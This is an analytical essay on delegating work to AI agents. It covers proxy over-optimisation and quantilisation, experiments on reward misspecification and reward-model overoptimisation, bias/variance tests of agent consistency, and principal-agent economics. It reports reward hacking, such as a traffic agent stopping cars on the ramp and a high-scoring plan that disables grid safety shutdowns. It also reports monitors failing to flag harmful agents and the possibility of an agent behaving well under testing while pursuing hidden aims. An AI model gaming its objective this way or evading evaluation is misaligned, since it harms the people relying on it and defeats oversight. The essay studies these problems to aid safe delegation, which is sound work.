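That step is doubtful. Two records of the grid's operation might differ only in whether the temperature at noon was 20.1 or 20.2 degrees. They are equally good, but only one can occur, depending on the weather. A cell that contains both is easier to reach than either alone, and one that contains every harmless variation could be much easier still. If a capable agent could keep the grid in the broad condition "running normally" nine times out of ten, the bound would fall to about 2.6 bits. The theorem would no longer rule out such an objective, but it gives only a minimum, so the objective might still be unsafe.

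Another assumption is that the principal fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment, so the objective has to cover so many possibilities. A principal who can see which outcomes are achievable, and can answer the agent's questions about them, needs to judge only those. Marklund and colleagues list this continual feedback as a possible remedy but leave its analysis to future work.

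The agent in the theorem is also a perfect optimiser. It knows its environment and always picks the policy with the highest score. Developers usually stop training AI systems well before that point, then deploy them with frozen parameters. Marklund and colleagues note that a frozen system does not explicitly optimise anything, though some researchers worry that it may behave as if it did.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes a short proof of the opposite case, in which perfect optimisation is safe. Suppose the objective scores every available policy within ε of its true value. The best policy then scores at most ε below its true value. The agent picks a policy that scores at least as high, and that policy's true value is at most ε below its score. The principal therefore loses at most 2ε, however capable the agent is. If values range from −1 to 1 and the error is at most 0.05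 everywhere, the loss is at most 0.1.

This is consistent with the information bound, because it may take that much information to keep the error small everywhere. An objective can be accurate on every example anyone has tested and still be badly wrong about the strange policies that only a strong optimiser would find.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that catastrophic proxies exist for a wide range of environments and tests. It leaves open how likely they are, because that would require assigning a probability to each proxy a principal might end up with. Marklund and colleagues do assign these probabilities, partly by treating rewards as independent. Their theorem is a good reason not to give a fixed objective to an agent of unlimited capability, but it doesn't show how close any real agent is to the danger.

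### Goldilocks' law

If a perfect optimiser is too dangerous and an uninformed policy is useless, an agent of intermediate capability may be better than both. Marklund and colleagues prove a result of this kind, which they call Goldilocks' law.

The agent starts with a random choice among the uninformed policies that tie for best. It then shifts the probabilities towards policies that score well on the proxy, but incurs a penalty for moving away from the random choice. A number λ sets the weight of the score relative to the penalty, so it measures optimisation pressure. Under the law, for any limit on information above zero, there is a proxy within that limit and a value of λ that let the agent do better than the contemporary value. This requires only that some of the tied policies may turn out to be better than others.

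Under the penalty, the agent multiplies the original probability of each policy by e^(λ × score) and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a grid operator has 1,000 plans that look equally good in advance. In reality, 900 of them are worth 0.5 and score 0 on the proxy, and 99 are worth 0.8 and score 1. The remaining plan, which disables the safety shutdowns, is worth −1 but scores 2.

| Pressure λ | Chance of the dangerous plan | Average proxy score | Average true reward |
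|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 3.2% | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 12% | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 59% | 1.56 | −0.26 |
| 10 | 99.6% | 2.00 | −0.99 |

Mild optimization pressure helps because there are many good plans and only one terrible one. But the terrible plan scores highest, so strong pressure selects it and does harm. As in the recommendation example, the proxy score rises throughout, so it can't be used to tell when the actual results have peaked.

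Goldilocks' law guarantees only that a suitable proxy and λ exist. It gives no method for finding them, and the gain over doing nothing may be tiny.

### Quantilisation

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI-safety research group, proposed a way to limit optimisation that comes with a guarantee. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the problem with an agent that tries to make money on the stock market and whose objective ignores whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, a *quantiliser*, ranks a set of ordinary actions, such as those a human trader might choose, by how well they meet the objective. It then picks at random from the best fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities.

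The guarantee follows from one observation. An action in the best fraction q becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and every other action becomes impossible. No action's probability therefore rises by more than a factor of 1/q. If harm is never negative, expected harm can't rise by more than that factor either:

expected harm ≤ (ordinary expected harm) ÷ q.

Suppose a company's buyers cause $1,000 of expected harm per decision. A quantiliser that picks from the top-scoring 1% of their actions causes at most $100,000 in expectation. It causes that much only if all the harm comes from those actions, and it may well cause far less.

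The company can also work the formula backwards to decide how strong an optimiser to use. If it can bear at most $20,000 of expected harm, it should set q at 5% or more. But these figures are averages. The ordinary $1,000 might come from a one-in-10,000 chance of losing $10 million, and setting q at 1% could raise that chance to one in 100.

In the example of the 1,000 plans, a quantiliser with q at 10% picks at random from the 99 good plans and the dangerous one. The average true reward is 0.78, well above the exponential rule's best result of about 0.58. The exponential rule raises the probability of the highest-scoring plan the most, while the quantiliser is equally likely to pick any plan in the top fraction. With q at 1%, the average drops to 0.62, and with q at 0.1%, the agent always picks the dangerous plan.

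Taylor also proved that no rule with the same safety limit gets a higher expected score on the objective than quantilising, as the essay *when to use quantilization* explains. The limit is that the agent may not make any action more than 1/q times as likely as before.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten one. Using the method requires knowing that most of the heap is sound, but not inspecting every apple. The paper also asks where such trusted distributions come from. The harm that human buyers cause is a poor guide to the harm an agent might cause if it has ten times their budget or can place orders they could not.

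Long tasks also weaken the guarantee. If an agent makes ten decisions and quantilises each one at 10%, a particular sequence of ten actions can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as if a person were choosing. The upper limit on harm for the whole task rises by the same factor. The agent could quantilise over complete plans instead, but then the principal needs a trustworthy collection of complete plans.

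The method also makes the agent less capable. A quantiliser at 1% acts about as well as people do on their best day in a hundred, and it will almost never find a plan that people would think of once in a billion attempts. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) judges that optimising less strongly would reduce performance a lot, and that the added safety would probably not justify the loss. It also describes a narrower measure, which limits the agent's planning horizon by ignoring consequences beyond a short period during training. This removes the incentive for elaborate long-term schemes without hindering short tasks.

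Whether to give up performance for a limit on harm depends on how serious a mistake would be. A company that can undo a bad purchase has little reason to give up much performance, but the operator of a power grid may have good reason to.

### Early experiments with stronger agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, also measured what happens to the true reward as agents get stronger. They built nine faulty proxies for that reward across four simulations: road traffic, the response to COVID-19, insulin dosing and the video game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy and varied the size of the neural networks by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

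In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars joining a highway. The true goal included short commutes, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped their own cars on the ramp. The many cars already on the highway no longer had to slow down, so average speed rose, but the average commute became much longer because some passengers never got onto the highway.

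The true reward fell as the networks grew for five of the nine proxies. For four of those five, the fall came with a sudden change in behaviour at a certain network size, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. A principal who had tested only the smaller networks would have seen no warning of these changes.

The type of error seems to have mattered. Four proxies included the right considerations but gave them the wrong weights, and true reward fell as networks grew under only one of them. It fell under four of the five proxies that measured the wrong thing or covered too small an area. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, and the results also depend on how one measures capability. In Riverraid, larger networks did no harm under a proxy that penalised jerky movement too lightly, but training an agent for longer under that proxy eventually did.

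Most of the proxies would have looked reasonable. In all but one of the settings that Pan and colleagues checked, the proxy was positively correlated with the true reward, and it usually remained so after training. They also tried to detect harmful agents automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted agent. In at least one setting, each detector rated a harmful agent as more suspicious than a harmless one less than 60% of the time, when random guessing would do so 50% of the time.

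The experiments used small networks in simulations, with faults that the researchers added deliberately. They show that a stronger agent can do worse on the same objective, but they don't show how often this happens with objectives that people write in earnest.

### Choosing among more and more answers

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studies the rewards that developers use to train chatbots. Developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers, train a *reward model* to predict those choices, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a proxy for people's judgment, and testing it against real people is expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters,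 on its choices.

One way to optimise is *best-of-n*, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moves the system from its original behaviour using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d as its square root, the true reward closely followed

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The reward rises, peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If choosing among 20 answers gave the best result, for example, choosing among about 10,000 would wipe out the entire gain. Gao and colleagues proposed the formula after looking at values of n up to 1,000, then tested it at up to 60,000, and it held.

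If a proxy equals the true reward plus random noise, and the reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, then stronger selection raises the true reward half as much as it raises the proxy. In these experiments the true reward declined, so the proxies' errors cannot all have been noise of this kind.

A chatbot with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance from its original behaviour, so the larger chatbot did not over-optimise sooner. This seems to conflict with the traffic results, where larger networks did worse. A likely explanation is that Pan and colleagues did not limit how far training moved the larger networks from their original behaviour, while Gao and colleagues compared systems that had moved equally far. If so, limiting that distance may work better than limiting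 size.

KL divergence is awkward to limit, though. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts the system step by step to earn more reward, used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a safe limit for one method is little guide to the other. Penalising divergence during training worked only like stopping early and did not make the optimisation any safer at a given divergence.

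Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on people's choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall with this method. The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also described these results well, though a simple quadratic in d was about as accurate.

### How much optimisation the feedback can support

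Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons made a proxy safer to optimise, but had no neat formula for how much safer. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one with a model close to that of Marklund and colleagues. If M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

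Beyond a certain point, more optimisation is no use without more feedback, and more feedback helps only slowly.

They tested the part about feedback with a 70-billion-parameter judge and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, and for each proxy they found the best result from choosing among up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the gains, while a straight line in M explained 57%. If the achievable gain is proportional to the square root of log M, 500 times as much feedback raises it by only about 40%.

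The exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. Plain log M fitted the results for the smallest proxy almost as well, and slightly better when the comparisons contained random errors. The judge was again a model rather than a person, and Aouad and colleagues selected among existing answers without training a chatbot.

The theory implies that the divergence a principal permits should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In best-of-n sampling, doubling the feedback justifies choosing among at most about twice as many answers. The theory doesn't give the first safe value of n, so the principal still has to find it by checking the true outcome.

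This theory doesn't account for the kind of catastrophe that Marklund and colleagues describe. Aouad and colleagues assume that the value of every answer comes from the same bell curve and that the original system picks answers without regard to value, so an agent that follows a useless proxy does no worse on average than the original system. But in the power-grid case, pursuing an arbitrary goal is much worse than carrying on as before. The formula is therefore a reasonable guide for choosing among a chatbot's answers, where a bad choice only produces a bad answer, but a poor guide for an agent that can change the grid's safety thresholds.

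## Testing whether the agent errs consistently or at random

We can't tell from one surplus of candles whether Andon Market's agent would over-order every time. If it would, the owners could cut each candle order by the usual excess, but that correction wouldn't help if the next order could just as easily be too small. A principal can find out whether an agent errs consistently by giving it the same task many times from the same starting point and comparing the results.

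### Splitting the error in two

Suppose a shop needs 100 candles, and three agents each prepare the order four times.

| Agent | Four orders | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 120, 120, 120, 120 | 400 | 0 | 400 | 0% |
| Erratic | 80, 120, 80, 120 | 0 | 400 | 400 | 100% |
| Mixed | 110, 130, 110, 130 | 400 | 100 | 500 | 20% |

The *bias* is the difference between the agent's average order and the right one. The *variance* is the average squared distance between the individual orders and their own average. If we measure the error as the average squared distance from the right order, the two parts add up exactly:

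error = bias² + variance.

Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error. The steady and erratic agents have the same error but need different remedies, because averaging the erratic agent's orders gives exactly 100, while averaging the steady agent's still gives 120. For a whole set of tasks, Hägele and colleagues divide the total variance by the total error, so the tasks with the largest errors count the most.

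The test needs a right answer to compare the results with. Without one, a principal can see how widely the results scatter but not whether their average is right. A principal who has told an agent only to "turn a profit" therefore has to decide what they would want in each test case before measuring bias.

The test also needs enough runs. Hägele and colleagues ran each question at least 30 times and found that their overall averages had settled by that point, though the figures for a single question might not have. An error that occurs in 1% of runs has a 74% chance of not appearing in 30 runs.

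### The Hot Mess experiments

Hägele and colleagues ran this test on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the openly available Qwen3 models. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), and fixing software bugs from the SWE-bench benchmark, where the target was code that passed every test. The researchers also asked the models safety questions, such as how they would respond to being disconnected. For multiple-choice answers, they mainly used a version of the split designed for probabilities, but the squared version gave similar results.

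Their clearest finding is that error-incoherence rose with length for all of these models, whether questions were grouped by how much a model wrote while reasoning or by how many actions it took on SWE-bench. In an extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers in almost every run when asked about being disconnected. The evidence from the safety questions is weaker than the rest, because the published plots for the multiple-choice versions leave out question sets without a noticeable trend.

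Harder questions usually take longer, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To check, Hägele and colleagues split each question's runs at the median length. The longer runs had clearly higher error-incoherence, even though they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

This rules out differences in difficulty between questions, but other explanations remain. A long argument can make more of the available answers look plausible than a short one can, and that may be due to the question rather than the model. A run may also be long because it went wrong early and the model kept trying to recover. The experiment shows that length predicts scattered errors, but not that it causes them. The prediction is still useful to a principal, because an unusually long run is a reason to check the result.

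The results for model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, the larger models' remaining errors were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models followed roughly the same pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not show the rise on the hardest general-knowledge questions. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence much better than size did.

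### A model trained to optimise

Hägele and colleagues also ran a small experiment to test whether a model learns the right goal before it learns to pursue that goal reliably. They wrote a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables by taking small steps downhill. They then trained language models with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters to predict the program's next step, and let each model take 2,048 steps on its own.

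Larger models ended up closer to the lowest point, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the correct objective faster than they learned to carry out long sequences of steps.

The models gave their single most likely output at each step, so the variance here came from the 4,096 different starting points, not from repeating the same task. The experiment therefore measures something slightly different from the candle test, and its models are far smaller than any a principal would use.

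### What averaging can repair

In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and the bias stayed the same, as theory predicts. If the mixed agent in the candle example prepared 25 independent orders and the shop placed one order for their average, the variance would fall from 100 to 4. The error would fall only from 500 to 404, because the agent would still order about 20 candles too many.

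Raising the reasoning budget, which lets the models think for longer, also slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. The effect was much smaller than the difference between naturally short and naturally long runs.

Averaging works only before the agent acts. A shop can compare 25 draft orders, but it can't send 25 payments and keep the average one. Hägele and colleagues note that this limit applies to agents in general, because an action usually can't be undone to allow another attempt.

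### Results on newer agents

Hägele and colleagues note that these models were among the best available in the summer of 2025. Newer ones have since replaced them. Later studies have repeated tasks on newer agents, mostly using different measures of consistency.

In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) gave 200 questions to four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and ran each question ten times. To answer, the agents had to search for documents and combine facts from them. When an agent took at most two different sequences of actions across the ten runs, it was right 82–87% of the time. When it took four or more sequences, it was right 41–65% of the time, though much of that difference arose because some questions were harder.

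Many of the errors still recurred. Of Claude's errors, 61% were on questions where it took nearly the same path every time and ended up wrong, compared with 25% for the older Llama 3.1. Taking the majority answer from three runs therefore raised accuracy by no more than two percentage points. Mehta attributes the recurring errors to one wrong action early on that commits the agent to a wrong path. On the hardest questions, however, about 30% of the consistent answers that the scoring marked wrong were correct but worded differently.

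Repeated runs were more useful for deciding when not to rely on the agent. For three of the four models, accepting an answer only when three runs agreed gave 87–88% accuracy on the 54–62% of questions where they did. This barely helped for Gemini 3 Pro. Agreement between runs was also a better warning of failure than the agent's stated confidence. When one failure and one success were drawn at random, the failure could be identified from agreement 65–74% of the time and from stated confidence 48–55% of the time, which is close to chance.

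These questions took about five steps each, so many recurring errors on them are compatible with more random errors on longer tasks. A SWE-bench result is harder to reconcile with that pattern: *Consistency Amplifies* (Mehta, 2026) found that 71% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures came from the same wrong interpretation in every run. But that study covered only ten tasks with five runs each, and an agent can misread a problem the same way every time and still write different code. Hägele and colleagues counted which tests the code passed, so they would have recorded some of those differences as variance.

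Agents doing office work have erred both at random and consistently. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on ordinary business software, Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled the same staff grievance three times with very different results, scoring zero in one run. On an expense claim, the model Doubao scored 0.10 out of 1 in all three runs. A principal who had seen only one run of each would not have known to retry the first agent and replace the second.

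Agents often succeed at a task on some runs and fail on others. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) reports that 22.5% of model-task pairs on the Toolathlon benchmark had both successes and failures. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released over two years and found that reliability had improved only slightly as capability grew. Reliability here includes consistency as well as other qualities, such as coping with reworded instructions. They score the consistency of an agent's results on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the fraction of runs in which it succeeds. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, while one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, so a high score is desirable only if the success rate is also high.

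The form of consistency a test measures also matters. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), one measure of consistency predicted whether an agent's work was correct and another did not. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds that an agent can behave the same way whenever it repeats a task and still lack a common strategy across different tasks. For example, a shop's agent might price candles identically in every run but price books on a different principle, which a test that repeats only one of those tasks would not reveal.

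### Where the idea came from

The phrase "hot mess" comes from a 2023 essay by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors. He proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, as people often do. Many arguments about the dangers of AI assume the opposite, that a highly intelligent system would consistently pursue a single wrong goal.

He tested the idea with a small survey, which Hägele and colleagues also describe in their paper. Volunteers listed 60 AI models, animals, well-known people and organisations. Five people ranked the whole list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence without knowing the hypothesis. Within each category, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

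Eleven people's opinions are weak evidence for a general law. The survey also asked how well an entity's behaviour could be explained as pursuing one fixed goal. That is closer to having consistent preferences than to making the same error in every run, and whether advanced agents must acquire consistent preferences is a separate dispute. A large company may look incoherent by this measure just because it has many goals, even if it pursues each of them reliably.

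### Objections to the paper

The essay *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the share of error due to variance doesn't measure how large the error is. In its example, nearly all the error of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is variance, but that doesn't mean the model lacks goals. It adds that a broken program that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. The candle agents illustrate the same problem. An agent with a bias² of 1 and a variance of 9 has an error-incoherence of 90%, but it is a far better buyer than the steady agent, whose error-incoherence is zero.

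Hägele and colleagues accept that the measure has this limit. In their revised summary, they explain that they wanted to know what the errors look like, not how often they occur, and that total error normally falls as models improve. One of them replied under the critical essay that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name. This coauthor also acknowledged that they did not study whether an agent's errors within a single run are related, and that some of their writing overstated what the results mean for superintelligent systems. They have since replaced "incoherence" with "error-incoherence" in the paper.

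The essay's other main objection is that benchmark errors may reveal nothing about goals. A small model that misses the same chemistry question in every run has a bias, but the cause may be a lack of chemistry knowledge. When a larger model gets the question right, the bias disappears without any change in goals. This objection also weakens the experiment with the bowl-shaped function, because the small models failed from lack of ability, not because they had a different goal.

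The opposite mistake is also possible, because an agent with aims of its own might behave well in every test if it expects to gain more later. Hägele and colleagues count the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal as bias, but the test can detect this only if the agent pursues that goal while being tested. A low bias score is therefore decent evidence that the agent is competent, but much weaker evidence that it is loyal.

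Hägele and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that we should not expect language models to become consistent optimisers without considerable effort, since only a tiny fraction of all possible systems behave that way. The essay replies that systems that write grammatical English are also a tiny fraction, yet training reliably produces them, and that AI companies are already putting considerable effort into making agents pursue long tasks. The reply is convincing as far as it goes. Rarity among all possible systems is weak evidence about what deliberate training will produce, so the argument has to rest on the experiments.

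Hägele and colleagues expect future AI failures to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. Their example is an AI system that lets a nuclear plant melt down because it was distracted by French poetry. Their results make such failures more plausible on long tasks, but they don't show how often an advanced agent would have a stable but wrong goal.

### When the target itself is wrong

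Hägele and colleagues raise the most important caveat for a principal with poor instructions when they divide bias into two parts. The first is the average gap between what the agent does and the objective it was trained on, and the second is the gap between that objective and what its developers wanted. They believe their own tasks had almost none of the second, since an exam question has a correct answer. They worry that the second part would come to dominate when the objective is badly specified, because the variance and the rest of the bias should shrink as agents become more capable.

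The test can't detect this part of the bias if it uses the faulty objective as its target. Suppose the owner of the candle shop mistakenly writes down 120 as the right order. The test would then find no bias or variance in the steady agent. Likewise, if Waddell & Reed had run its selling program a thousand times in the same market, the program would have sold 9% of the volume every time, as instructed. Only a comparison with what the company wanted, including a tolerable price, would have shown an error.

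### What each kind of error costs

Suppose an agent makes n decisions, each involving $1 million. It loses 1% per decision on average, and its results vary randomly around that average with a standard deviation of 10%. The expected total loss grows in proportion to n. If the random errors are independent, they partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of n.

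| Decisions | Total steady loss | Spread from random errors | Variance as a share of the error in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $100,000 | 99% |
| 100 | $1 million | $1 million | 50% |
| 10,000 | $100 million | $10 million | 1% |

Every row describes the same agent. Its errors look almost entirely random in single decisions but almost entirely systematic in the final balance after 10,000 decisions. High error-incoherence on individual tasks is therefore no reason to ignore bias when the agent will repeat those tasks thousands of times.

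The steady loss is also harder to detect. After 30 test decisions, the average result is still uncertain by about 1.8 percentage points, so a 1% loss is easy to miss. Reducing the uncertainty to half a point takes about 400 decisions. If the principal runs these tests with real money, the agent will on average have lost $4 million by then.

This arithmetic is compatible with the finding that longer runs have more random errors, because the 10,000 decisions are separate and a mistake in one doesn't affect the next. Within a single run, however, each action starts from where the previous one left off, so a small random mistake can send everything after it in the wrong direction. *Capable but Unreliable* describes errors in choosing tools that build up gradually in this way.

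### When errors do not cancel

Random errors cancel only if they are close to independent. If every pair of decisions has the same correlation ρ, the spread of the total is

$100,000 × √(n + n(n − 1)ρ).

If the errors in different decisions have a correlation of just 0.01, the spread over 10,000 decisions is about $100 million instead of $10 million, as large as the steady loss. Nobody would notice such a weak correlation by comparing two decisions.

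Errors can easily become linked across decisions. If one model buys stock for 500 shops, a misleading supplier notice can cause it to make the same mistake for all of them on the same day. The mistake looks like bias if we examine only that day, but random if we examine several years of different notices. Using models from several companies may not prevent shared mistakes. Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that the errors of different models become more alike as the models become more capable.

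The calculation also depends on each decision involving a fixed $1 million. If the agent stakes all the money it controls each time, random errors lose money even when they average zero. A gain of 10% followed by a loss of 10% leaves 99% of the original amount, and after 50 such pairs only about 61% is left.

Random errors stop cancelling out if one action can empty the account, because no later decision can make up for it. Suppose an agent earns 1% on the whole account in 999 decisions out of 1,000 and loses everything in the other one. Its average result is a gain of about 0.9% per decision. But the chance that any money is left after 1,000 decisions is 37%, and after 10,000 it is about one in 22,000. A test of 30 decisions would miss the fatal error 97% of the time.

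For a similar reason, Rabanser and colleagues leave harm out of their overall reliability score. An average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%, so they treat safety as a separate, hard limit.

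## Setting the terms of the delegation

Protection against a rare but ruinous decision has to come from the terms of the delegation, such as what the agent may do alone and when it must ask for approval. People have long written such terms for employees, builders and brokers, and economists have studied why they so often work less well than people hoped.

### Hidden actions and hidden information

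*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) defines an agency relationship as a contract under which one person (the principal) engages another (the agent) to perform a service and gives the agent some authority to make decisions. The principal-agent problem is that if both look after their own interests, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal.

The problem is hard because the agent knows things that the principal doesn't. A shop owner who is away all week can't tell whether poor sales come from a lazy manager or a wet month. Economists call this *hidden action*, or moral hazard. A builder bidding for a job knows what the work will cost him, but the customer doesn't. This is *hidden information*, or adverse selection.

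A simple contract is occasionally enough. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes one in which the agent buys the project for a fixed sum and keeps everything the project earns. The agent then bears the loss from any waste, so nobody has to monitor it. But the agent must be able to afford the price and be indifferent to the risk, and few agents meet both conditions.

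Otherwise, the principal pays for *monitoring*, which for Jensen and Meckling includes budget limits and operating rules as well as inspection. The agent may pay for *bonding*, for example by leaving a deposit that it forfeits if it misbehaves. Whatever harm remains is the *residual loss*. Suppose an owner spends $5,000 a year checking a manager and still loses $8,000 to bad decisions. If another $3,000 of checks would prevent only $2,000 of those losses, the owner is better off accepting them.

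### Rewarding one thing and hoping for another

Principals often monitor agents by counting something, and the agents soon learn what is being counted. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of a 1975 article, describes an insurance company that measured the accuracy of its health claims staff by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers who were paid too little complained, but those who were paid too much usually kept quiet, so new staff quickly learned to pay whenever they were in doubt.

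The company's annual raises did little to encourage good work. Outstanding workers got 5%, nearly everyone else got 4%, and people guilty of gross negligence got 3%. But anyone absent or late three times in six months lost the whole raise, so the company got good attendance rather than the good work it hoped for.

Kerr also reports that Broward County, Florida, paid court-appointed psychiatrists $325 for finding a person incapacitated and $125 for finding them competent. Of the 598 cases that began and ended in 1993, 570 resulted in a finding of incapacity. The fees may not explain much of that, since people may have brought only clear cases to court, but they gave the psychiatrists a financial reason to find people incapacitated.

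Kerr blames managers' fondness for simple numbers, among other causes. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, reply that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that rewards that seem inconsistent can then be sensible. Whether a reward does harm depends on how the goals compete for the agent's effort, which a model can make precise.

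### Ten units of effort

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an agent who divides effort between several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. Suppose a manager has ten units of effort to divide between growth, which the owner can measure, and upkeep, which she can't. The value of the business is growth effort multiplied by upkeep effort, so the business is worth nothing if either gets no effort.

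With flat pay, the manager gains nothing by favouring either task and is willing to follow the owner's instruction to split effort equally. The business is then worth 5 × 5 = 25. If the owner adds even a small bonus for growth, the manager loses some of that bonus with every unit of effort spent on upkeep, so the manager puts all ten units into growth and the business is worth 10 × 0 = 0.

| Pay | Growth effort | Upkeep effort | Value |
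|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Small bonus for growth | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Large bonus for growth, which draws out extra effort | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal bonuses, if the owner could measure both | 7 | 7 | 49 |

The bonus fails even if the measure of growth is perfectly accurate. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that flat pay is best in a case like this, even when the agent doesn't mind risk. Their result resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about missing attributes.

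The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that neither task can replace the other. If value were the sum of the two efforts, the small bonus would do no harm and the large one would raise value from 10 to 14. The second is that people do some work without a bonus. A manager who gave only three units of effort without one would still produce 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, but a manager who gave none would produce nothing under flat pay either.

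Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider splitting the work between two managers, with one paid a bonus for growth and the other a flat wage for upkeep. If the first supplies 14 units and the second 10, the business is worth 140, compared with 100 if both receive flat pay and supply 10 each. This works only if the growth manager can't damage what the other maintains. Factory workers paid by the piece, for example, may abuse the machines they share.

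A principal can also forbid competing activities instead of rewarding the desired one. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts tighter restrictions where performance is harder to measure, so an office may let a salesperson on commission make personal calls but not a clerk on a fixed wage. By the same reasoning, an agent whose work is hard to judge should have less freedom, however capable it is.

### Why the terms always have gaps

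A *complete contingent contract* would specify what the agent receives for every action in every possible situation. Nobody can write one for a job of any complexity, because people can't foresee every situation, drafting takes time, and some terms would be useless because no court could verify whether anyone had broken them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but the parties presumably don't intend the buyer to pay for rotten peas or the seller to deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop.

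They argue that an AI system's objective is an incomplete contract too, for much the same reasons. Designers can't think of everything, extra detail costs money, and they don't know how to train for some of what they want. Objectives are therefore normally misspecified, even when the engineering is careful. Parties may also deliberately leave a term open because they expect to know more later, planning to renegotiate it or let a third party settle it.

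People can work under incomplete contracts because much outside the contract fills the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example from other researchers, in which a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room. Someone later puts a vase in its path. The robot gets a reward for carrying boxes and no penalty for breaking things, so it knocks the vase over. A person on the same terms would walk around it, because otherwise she might have to pay for the vase, lose her job or get a bad reputation, and she would probably feel ashamed.

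The employer relies on all this when he hires her, and she relies on it too. If he locks her out of the building, nobody will expect her to finish the job.

### What fills the gaps for an AI system

An instruction to leave everything undisturbed would be a poor substitute. The boxes might contain medical equipment that injured patients need at once, and then nobody would care about the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing a community's values into the machine is just as hopeless, because those values vary so much with place and circumstance. They propose building systems that can predict which actions the people around them would condemn, and that treat such condemnation as a reason against an action.

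The prediction has become much easier since 2018. A modern language model, trained on an enormous amount of human writing, can usually tell that a removal firm's customer would mind about the vase. Making the system act on that knowledge is harder, as in the story of the Outcome Pump.

General knowledge also doesn't include facts about a particular principal. A shop's AI agent may know that shops value regular customers, but not that one elderly customer always pays at the end of the month. A new employee would hear this from a colleague, but the agent learns it only if it asks or if somebody puts it in the instructions or a record.

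Training therefore fills most of the gaps for an AI system, and the principal has to fill the rest. Courts can still decide who pays for the vase, but the prospect of a judgment restrains the agent only if training has given it a reason to care.

### Where the comparison with employees fails

Economists' remedies assume an agent who wants something the principal can give or take away. An AI system may have no wage or career, so threatening to fire it may have no effect. It also can't buy the project or leave a deposit, because it has no savings, although the company that supplies it could offer a guarantee.

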